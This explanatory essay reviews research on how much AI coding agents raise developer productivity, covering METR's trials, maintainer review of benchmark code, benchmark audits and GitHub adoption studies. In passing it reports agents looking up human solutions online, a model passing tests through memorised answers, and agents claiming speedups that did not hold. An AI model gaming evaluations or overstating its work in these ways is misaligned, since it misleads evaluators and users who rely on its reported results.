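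*We need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends comparing successive models in this way, among other designs, because nobody has to give up AI. It estimates the cost at roughly $10,000 per new model, for 50 tasks of about an hour each. Researchers could in principle multiply successive results to estimate the total gain since an early model, but each comparison would use different tasks, and the errors would accumulate. The essay also warns that AI companies train new models on the clear, checkable tasks that such studies need, so the measured speedup would probably be larger than the speedup across engineers' work as a whole.

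Outside events can sometimes provide a comparison without volunteers. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8. Having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). However, before the model came out, the Fable 5 users already got about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week, so there was little room for improvement. Most of them switched to Opus 4.8 during the suspension, so this too is mainly a comparison of two models. Hua also notes that measuring time saved would take a randomized trial.

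The August 2026 trial at an IT services firm in India assigned one group to work without AI, although Bowley doubts that anyone can still design an effective controlled experiment now that everyone uses it. The trial combines several of METR's remedies, with half-day sessions, fixed tasks and random assignment of people. It can't replace a study of experts working on their own projects. Selection could also still be a problem, because the researchers expected about a quarter of the employees not to attend. If employees knew their group in advance and those assigned to work without AI were more likely to stay away, the groups would no longer be comparable.

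## Code that passes tests and code that would be merged

Benchmarks don't need developers who are willing to work without AI, so they avoid the selection problem that undermined METR's second trial. Their main weakness is that they usually grade code only with tests, while maintainers also look for problems those tests can't detect.

A change is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it without substantial further work. It has to fix the problem, which tests can usually check. It also mustn't break other parts of the code, which a benchmark can detect only where the project already has tests. The change needs tests of its own, so that nobody undoes the fix later without noticing, and documentation for anything new. It should also follow the project's style and be readable to other people.

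### Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks from the slowdown trial

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested an AI agent on 18 tasks that developers in the slowdown trial had already completed. Fifteen came from stdlib and three from hypothesis, a testing library for Python. The tasks had taken the developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, worked alone and never saw the tests the developers had written.

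The agent's code passed all of those tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed one PR for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as it stood, even though four had passed the tests. The table shows how many PRs had each kind of problem.

| Problem | PRs that failed the tests (11) | PRs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
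| Too few tests | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Every PR had at least three of these problems. Apart from core functionality, the problems were about as common in PRs that passed the tests as in those that failed, so a test score may be a poor measure of the rest of the work. But only four PRs passed. Finding no mergeable PRs among 15 is compatible with a true merge rate of up to about a fifth, and finding none among the four that passed is compatible with a rate of more than half. METR's first chart of the result wrongly showed no uncertainty.

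The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these PRs mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took, so a PR that isn't mergeable can still save time. The estimates are very rough, though, because the reviewers didn't maintain these projects. They could also see the human solution, so they knew what the finished version should look like.

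The agent's instructions may explain some of the failures. They didn't mention documenting the code, and they required proof that the change worked rather than permanent tests in the project's style. They explain formatting errors less well, because they included running the project's style checks. The researchers excluded several other runs in which the agent found the human's solution on GitHub.

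### A string-slicing function

One of the stdlib tasks was to write a function that returns part of a string without splitting any visible characters. JavaScript stores some emoji, such as a family of four, as several units. Its built-in slicing function counts those units, so it can split the emoji. The new function had to count whole visible characters, so that requesting the second character of a string containing a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, in that order, returns the pizza.

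The human-written solution counts the characters with an existing stdlib function, then walks through the string and copies the characters in the requested range. The agent wrote a helper that finds every boundary between characters. Its solution uses those boundaries to count the characters and to slice the string at the start and end of the requested range. Both versions passed 26 thorough test cases, and METR considers them functionally identical.

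The agent's version still wasn't mergeable. It was longer, partly because it didn't use the existing counting function, and it added redundant type checks on its inputs. The PR also lacked adequate tests and documentation and had formatting errors. None of this affects what the function returns, and the reviewer estimated the fixes would take 15 minutes.

Tests also sometimes leave behavior unchecked. On another stdlib task, a function had to run a given operation on every element of an array. The agent's version returned the array afterward, and the human's returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify what the function should return, and no test covered it.

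### Blind review by four maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written PRs for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The PRs came from earlier benchmark runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

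The maintainers also reviewed 47 golden patches, the human-written changes their projects had merged. They knew some of the PRs came from humans but not which ones. They may have guessed in some cases, because AI-written code can have a recognizable style and the golden patches were already part of their projects.

METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The automated checks that usually run on a PR weren't available for such old versions of the code, so the maintainers had to rely on being told that a change had passed its tests. They also ignored missing tests, the most common problem in the 2025 study, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones.

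The main analysis counts changes that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. On average across the five models, roughly 57% of all changes passed the tests, and maintainers would have merged roughly 22% of all changes. The difference is 34.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2.

### The adjustment for reviewer noise

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches, even though all of them had been good enough to merge at the time. If maintainers turn down a third of known good work, some of their rejections of AI code must also reflect strictness or inconsistency rather than bad code. METR therefore divides each model's result by the result for golden patches:

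$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of the model's changes accepted}}{\text{share of golden patches accepted}}$$

A model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The test scores don't change, because every golden patch passes the tests. The adjustment raises the average merge rate from about 22% to 33% and reduces the gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7).

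The correction is reasonable but imprecise. With only 47 golden patches, the true acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The formula also assumes that reviewers may reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accepted one in five of the bad changes that pass tests, the adjusted merge rate would be about 23% rather than 33%, and the gap would be wider.

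Most of the rejected golden patches were apparently close to acceptable. Maintainers rated the average golden patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and about 85% of the golden patches as at least 80% of the way. When METR counted any change rated above 80% as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so small disagreements over finishing touches can't explain the gap.

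The gap also differed widely between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had one reviewer, so these differences could come from the projects, their issues or the reviewers' personal standards.

### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes had poor code quality, for example verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code. The most serious failures passed the benchmark's tests without correctly fixing the issue, which means the tests were too weak even to check whether the code worked.

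The types of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing changes. Claude Opus 4 had a similar merge rate to 3.7, but more of its failures involved only code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the newest Claude models, but METR found its code quality substantially worse.

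A maintainer's decision to merge or reject a change doesn't show this progression. A change with the wrong variable names is much closer to useful than one that doesn't fix the bug, but both count as rejections. So models can improve considerably for a while without any change in their merge rate.

METR also converted the results to time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the benchmark's tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. This sevenfold difference comes from the same reviews as the 24-point gap. It is so large because success rates on SWE-bench Verified fall only gradually as issues get longer, so a moderately lower success rate greatly reduces the issue length at which the model succeeds half the time. The exact horizons are also unreliable because most of the issues are short and have only rough time estimates.

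### Whether merge rates improved more slowly

If test scores overstate usefulness by a constant amount, they can still show how fast AI is improving. Forecasts based on them would be less reliable if scores rose while the share of mergeable code stayed the same. The March study provides good evidence of a gap but very little evidence about whether it is growing.

| Changes included | Gap between test score and merge rate, in points (standard error) | Gap in yearly gains, in points (standard error) |
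|---|---|---|
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

In every row, the gap between the test score and the adjusted merge rate is large compared with its standard error. In the main analysis, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, a difference that isn't quite statistically significant at the 5% level. Leaving out GPT-5, the only model that wasn't the best on the benchmark when it came out, reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR treats the slower trend as suggestive at most.

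Even a real difference of 9.6 points a year would fit a pattern in which more code passed the tests in 2025 than in 2024, and passing code was about as likely to be mergeable. Test scores in the sample rose by roughly 28 points a year, and after the adjustment, maintainers accepted about 58% of the changes that passed. If that share had stayed constant, the merge rate would have risen by about 16 points a year, or 12 fewer than the test score. The measured difference is slightly smaller than that, so it wouldn't mean that code quality was falling behind.

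Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post from March 2026, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same merge rates. It argues that the rates rose once around the end of 2024, if at all, and that AI models hadn't become better programmers for over a year. To test this, the author fitted a rising line, a single step and a constant to the merge rates of five models. With each type of curve, the author predicted each model's merge rate from the other four. The constant had the lowest average squared error (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the line (0.0129).

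These errors correspond to typical misses of 10, 11 and 11 points, so the constant predicts only slightly better. The test also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before any of the other models, which all appeared within about seven months of each other. When the author leaves it out, the line has to extend far beyond the four remaining points, and any noise in them becomes a large error. A constant can therefore have a smaller error even if merge rates are rising steadily. Entropic Thoughts is right that the data don't establish an improvement during 2025, but five noisy points can't rule one out either.

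Readers who replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong objected to the choice of models. The sample mixes models from several tiers and companies, and GPT-5's weak code quality lowers the recent end of the trend. The sample also stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which several people considered clearly better. The author acknowledges these reports but notes that people made similar claims throughout 2025 and that nobody had measured the newer models' merge rates as carefully.

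### One attempt, little guidance and old issues

The agents in both METR studies had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors usually get comments and revise their work, and the golden patches had already been through that process. One reader on LessWrong suspected that maintainers accept fewer than half of human PRs on the first pass. METR says it isn't comparing AI with humans under equal conditions. A fair comparison would let both respond to reviews and count the time everyone spends. The lack of feedback is a strong objection to using the merge rate to measure what AI can contribute to a team. But it doesn't justify reading a benchmark score as the share of issues an agent can resolve on its own, because agents get no reviewer feedback on the benchmark either.

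Better instructions would probably also help. Both studies used basic scaffolds, and METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards. An agent told to write documentation and reuse existing functions should do so more often. Instructions about style will help less with changes that don't fix the issue or that break other code. Neither study tested better instructions, so the gaps they measured reflect ordinary agents of the time rather than the best results possible with those models.

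The age of the issues could bias the result in either direction. Maintainers judged code for old versions of their projects, and their standards may have changed since the original merge. That would lower the acceptance rate for golden patches too, so the adjustment should correct for much of it. But if the maintainers recognized golden patches and were more lenient toward them, the adjustment would be too small and AI code would look worse than it is. They also saw the same issue several times with different solutions, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

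Maintainers may eventually care less about some of these standards. Conventions and documentation help people navigate the code, and an agent that can quickly read a whole project may need them less. METR considers this shift possible but somewhat unlikely, because the same qualities generally help as projects grow. Standards already vary widely between projects. One LessWrong reader accepts every AI-written PR in a one-person project and fixes problems later, which sacrifices quality for speed. An agent could therefore be very useful in that project while failing nearly every review in scikit-learn.

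### Faults in the tests

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that weren't in the issue. For example, one set of tests for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the problem description. In one problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the agent gets a description of one bug, but the original pull request fixed three and the tests cover all of them.

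The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that its model struggled with. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of all 500, so a model without luck or inside knowledge would have trouble scoring much above 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%. Because of how OpenAI chose the problems, the audit would also rarely have found tests that are too easy to pass, which is the fault METR's maintainers encountered.

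OpenAI's result casts doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject any change that fails the tests. METR checked 31 failing changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution, but the sample was small and not random. Suppose that 16% of the issues had tests that wrongly reject working code and, generously, that the models had solved all of those issues. If maintainers accepted those solutions at the usual rate, the adjusted merge rate would rise by about 9 points, which still leaves most of the 24-point gap.

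OpenAI also found that models had seen parts of the benchmark in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django. If memorization explains all 31 solutions, it added 6 points to GPT-5.2's score. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems for up to 15 turns. Each reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

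The replacement didn't stay useful for long. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Many have overly strict tests or incomplete instructions, but this audit also found tests that let unfinished work pass. Human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%.

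A model that solves 80.3% of the tasks when 30% are broken must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the solutions, or benefited from tests that check too little, but there is no way to tell which from the score. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing AI.

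### Benchmarks with maintainers' criteria

Several new benchmarks grade code on more than whether it passes tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers built the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether the code works, breaks anything, passes the project's style checks and changes only what it needs to, as well as the code's quality.

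Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A solution that violates any of them gets zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets, weighted by importance. FrontierCode also grades the agent's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where a test that detects the problem should fail. When a correct solution uses different names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests to fit it, which avoids rejections like the one over `get_annotation`.

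The criteria can be strict. In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning a program prints. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The result looks the same on the screen, but if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there. The maintainer treats this as a blocker, although others might merge the change and ask for a correction later.

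Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. The table combines results from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) and *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026), all published between July and October.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1, hardest 100 tasks | FrontierCode 2.0 |
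|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |

Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. Opus 4.8's score on the hardest 100 tasks rose from 34.3% to 46.5% when Cognition revised the benchmark, although the model hadn't changed. Within version 1.1, newer models clearly do better. Opus 4.8 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.7, compared with about 4 points higher on each of two benchmarks graded by tests, where Opus 4.7 was already above 80%. These results are better evidence than METR's results for five models that mergeable code is becoming more common, at least on these tasks. They can't establish what happened during 2025, because the table doesn't include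 any of the models whose code METR's maintainers reviewed.

Version 2.0 has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For instance, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Cognition's own SWE-2 was within 5 points of Opus 5.5 on the older version but scores only about half as much on the new one. Models that score similarly on one set of criteria can evidently differ a lot on a stricter one.

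FrontierCode grades solutions with tests and language models that apply criteria maintainers wrote in advance. No maintainer reads the individual solutions. This makes grading more consistent but may miss problems nobody foresaw. The scores also combine correctness and quality, so they don't show how much working code fails only on quality. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which makes its results harder to check. It also ranks its own models against competitors'. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition, so it isn't an independent replication. According to the page, version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which an agent looked up the solution online.

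*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports results from a separate benchmark of 100 tasks in 87 projects, which also has criteria for what a maintainer would refuse to merge. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines, while the golden patches in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 is next at 46.5%. On 80 of the tasks, no model got full credit in all five attempts.

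The absolute scores are a poor guide to ordinary work, because Pigott chose tasks that are difficult for current models and gives partial credit. But Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead both here and on FrontierCode 2.0, so their lead seems unlikely to depend on one company's criteria. They also produce a good deal of acceptable code in changes many times the size of those in METR's March study, where the best models of 2025 often failed review on changes of a few lines.

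### Agent-written PRs in real projects

Whether a pull request (PR) gets merged depends on much more than the agent that wrote it, which limits the use of merges as an alternative to benchmarks. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analyzes 8,106 bug-fixing PRs by five coding agents. Maintainers merged many of them, but a substantial share stayed open or were closed without a merge. Failing tests and incomplete fixes were common reasons, but so were problems with timing or workflow. According to the literature review in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a study of 33,000 agent PRs found that the unmerged ones tend to involve larger changes and fail automated checks more often.

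*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on manual inspection of 717 PRs, warns against judging agents by whether their PRs are merged. A maintainer may close a good PR for reasons unrelated to the code, and another may be merged only because a person repaired it. The person who used the agent may also merge the result without anyone else looking at it, so *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) recommends requiring a third party's approval. Developers also choose which agent-written changes to submit. Hua's Fable 5 users got about 93% of their PRs merged within a week, but this doesn't mean that 93% of the model's first attempts were mergeable.

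Reviewers also accept code that doesn't work as described. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged PRs in which agents claimed to have made a program faster. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the program slower, and nearly half changed how the program behaves on inputs that their tests didn't cover. In a larger set of such changes, only one in nine included a test of speed. Human-written code that passed review can also be wrong. While auditing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition often found subtle errors in solutions that projects had merged, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution now differs from the original PR.

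## Faster tasks, more code and more valuable work

Some mergeable changes matter far more than others, and AI affects which ones people choose to make, because people do more of a kind of task when it gets faster. The measured gain therefore depends on whether researchers measure it on the work people did before AI, on the work they do now, or by the value of the work.

### Three kinds of uplift

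Uplift is the factor by which AI raises productivity. *Formal Uplift*, a METR note by Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), distinguishes three versions. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people could do their pre-AI workload with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their current workload would take without AI. Uplift in value is how many times more valuable AI makes their work.

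Suppose task $j$ takes $t^0_j$ hours without AI and $t^1_j$ hours with it, and someone does it $x^0_j$ times before getting AI and $x^1_j$ times afterward. Then

$$U_{\text{old}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j}, \qquad U_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}.$$

Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four PRs, each taking an hour, and AI halves the time for a PR but doesn't help with documents. If the engineer still spends half the day on documents and half on PRs, they now produce four documents and eight PRs. The old workload would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 8/6, or 33%. The new workload would have taken 12 hours by hand, an uplift of 12/8, or 50%. The gain in value depends on how useful extra PRs are without extra documents. If value is the square root of documents times PRs, it rises from 4 to about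 5.7, or 41%.

The three figures differ more as AI gets faster. If a PR takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the engineer goes from producing four documents and 0.8 PRs a day to four documents and four PRs.

| Uplift | PRs twice as fast | PRs five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| In value | +41% | +124% |
| On new tasks | +50% | +200% |

The gain in value falls between the other two because the engineer could have chosen a different mix. In the first case, AI would have let the engineer keep the old mix and do a third more of everything. The engineer chose the new mix, so it must be worth at least a third more than the old one. Before AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new mix in a day but preferred the old mix, so the new mix can't be worth more than 1.5 times the old one.

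This argument relies on the assumptions that doing a third more of everything is worth a third more and that people allocate their time well. If the engineer enjoys working with AI and so spends seven hours a day on PRs, they finish 14 PRs and one document. Uplift on new tasks is then 88%, but the value of the day's work falls by 6%.

Even when people choose well, uplift on new tasks can greatly overstate the gain in value. Cunningham and Whitfill call the worst cases "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Suppose an app takes 40 hours by hand and one hour with AI, and its maker spends the other seven hours of the day on work that AI doesn't speed up. Uplift on new tasks is 47/8, or almost sixfold. But the maker gave up one hour of other work for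 the app and wouldn't have given up 40, so its value could be anywhere between one and 40 hours of that work.

Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that this partly explains why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly. Slow adoption would produce the same pattern, so the national figures alone are weak evidence for their explanation.

### Where METR's trials fall

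METR's two trials come closest to measuring uplift on old tasks, because developers listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so they mostly had to list work they were willing to do by hand. The speedup factor from AI was 0.84 in early 2025, meaning that developers worked more slowly with it. In late 2025, the factor was 1.22 for returning developers and 1.04 for new ones.

Some of the tasks that developers withheld from the second trial were probably new in this sense, perhaps including the one that would have taken 20 hours by hand. A measure of old-task uplift should exclude new tasks, so withholding a task biases the estimate only if the developer would otherwise have done it by hand.

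These results would be lower bounds on the gain in value if people always used AI well. Cunningham and Whitfill assume that AI never makes a task take longer, which is reasonable only if people know when to ignore it. The developers in the first trial didn't, so 0.84 isn't a reliable lower bound. Some may have lost more value by spending time on tasks where they overrated AI, and others may have gained by doing useful work they would otherwise have skipped.

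Self-reported speed and time savings estimated from agent transcripts are closer to uplift on new tasks, because they include work that people wouldn't have done by hand. Counts of finished items can exceed all three measures. The engineer in the first example produces 100% more PRs but only 41% more value.

### Code, commits and releases on GitHub

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much gains in coding increase the output of finished software. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. They studied autocomplete in 2022 and two kinds of agents in 2025. Interactive agents work alongside a supervising developer, while autonomous agents take an assignment and return a pull request.

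This wasn't a randomized trial. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when hidden AI use was less common. They compared how much each developer's weekly output had changed from its earlier average. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial experimentation had passed.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
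|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

A release is a numbered version of a project's code, packaged for users. The column for autonomous agents counts only the agents' own output, so those gains come on top of the others. Adding the columns gives about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. These totals are rough because they combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with others who adopted agents three years later.

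People often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of coding, which could make any tool look effective. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro showed no lasting effect, but people who started using Docker, which packages software to run the same way on any computer, made 23% more commits. Even if the whole Docker effect came from timing, most of the 109% increase for interactive agents would remain.

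Demirer and colleagues also consider their autocomplete estimates consistent with the earlier trials at three companies, but the two sets of results match only loosely. Those trials found 26% more pull requests and 14% more commits, while the GitHub study found 11% more pull requests and 36% more commits.

The averages give every developer equal weight, so an increase from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21 commits a week. The 62% figure is probably a better guide for people who program full time.

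Results for releases also varied by tool. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, but the estimates for Copilot's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were about 1% and 0%, with standard errors of 8 and 4 points. These gaps may reflect differences between the tools, between the people who chose them, or both.

### Why gains shrink on the way to a release

Demirer and colleagues describe software production as a chain in which lines of code go into files, files into commits, commits into pull requests, and so on up to releases. Every stage also needs other work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to include. If AI speeds up only the first stage, the human work available at the later stages limits how much gets finished.

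Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by $G_{s-1}$ and the human work at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage then rises by a factor of

$$G_s = \left[\theta\, G_{s-1}^{\,\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the previous stage's output, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more code can make up for less human work. When $\sigma$ is below 1, code and human work are complements, and neither is much use without the other.

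The researchers fitted the model to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code, and got $\theta \approx 0.75$ and $\sigma \approx 0.25$. With these values, the model gives about 55% more files, 30% more commits and 9% more releases for 228% more lines, close to the measured effects. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only slightly more than 9%.

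Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which is inconsistent with the model if agents only help write code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help with later stages. They expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow as AI takes over more stages. They caution that the model is highly simplified, and it assumes that every stage depends on human work in the same way.

Some of the shrinkage may come from the measures used. Agents write longer code, which inflates line counts but can't explain why releases rise less than commits. The release estimates also come from a much smaller group, because the researchers could include only developers who had made releases before adopting the tool. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects shrank in the same way among more and less active developers, so the change of sample probably isn't the main cause.

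Releases are also an imperfect measure of value. A project that publishes a new version every month makes 12 releases a year no matter how much each one adds. A 20% increase in releases could therefore come with a much larger increase in useful features, or with none.

### More apps without more use

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of value in app stores. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the agents of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions also increased sharply, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But the total use of each month's new apps during their first three months didn't rise in any of the three stores.

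The share of new iOS apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that people are finding apps that suit them better, but that conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third.

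Many of the extra apps may be ones that were easy to make but that few people want. People also have limited time to discover new apps, so even good ones may take longer than three months to find users. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations. Their data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, so they would miss any gains in its value.

### Code quality after adoption

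*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor had faster development in the short term but more complex code in the long term. Complex code is harder to change, so some of the early gain may be lost later. The late-2024 trial in which developers extended each other's code found no such loss after one round of changes.

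Newer models may write better code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that many of the company's staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. These are opinions about the company's own product. Anthropic also reports that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Such reviews could reduce the harm from mistakes in AI-written code, whatever the code's average quality.

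### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as before agents arrived. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The report gives the baseline inconsistently, as 2021–2024, 2021–2025 or 2024 alone. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 but began to rise in 2025, so including that year would raise the baseline.

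Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the code also does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid an engineer to spend four years on them.

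In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what the eightfold increase implies about researchers' total output. Kwa's measure, researcher uplift, is the factor by which all of a researcher's activities would have to speed up to be as useful as AI is. The simplest version of the model is

$$Y = q_c^{\,\beta}\, q_o^{\,1-\beta},$$

where $Y$ is the value of the research, $q_c$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ is the amount of other work and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code increases by a factor $M$ and other work stays the same, researcher uplift is

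$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

If half of working time goes to coding, an eightfold increase multiplies value by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. This is the same rule by which doubling PRs raised value by 41%.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that researchers spent half their time coding. Half was roughly the median answer when Kwa asked people what seemed reasonable. Uplift would be about 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. It exceeds 2 only if they spent more than a third of their time coding.

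### Whether more code can replace other research work

The simple model fixes how well extra code can make up for a lack of other research work, but Kwa found that this assumption has surprisingly little effect on uplift. Uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 when $\sigma$, which here denotes the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work, ranges from 0.5 to 2.

The estimate of uplift is about the same whether or not code can easily replace other work, because the amount of code is already known. If code is of little use without other work, researchers should spend less time coding as it gets faster. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding at least 23 times as fast, for $\sigma$ below 0.5, and this would free up a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers should spend nearly all their time coding, and a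 much smaller speedup would explain the increase.

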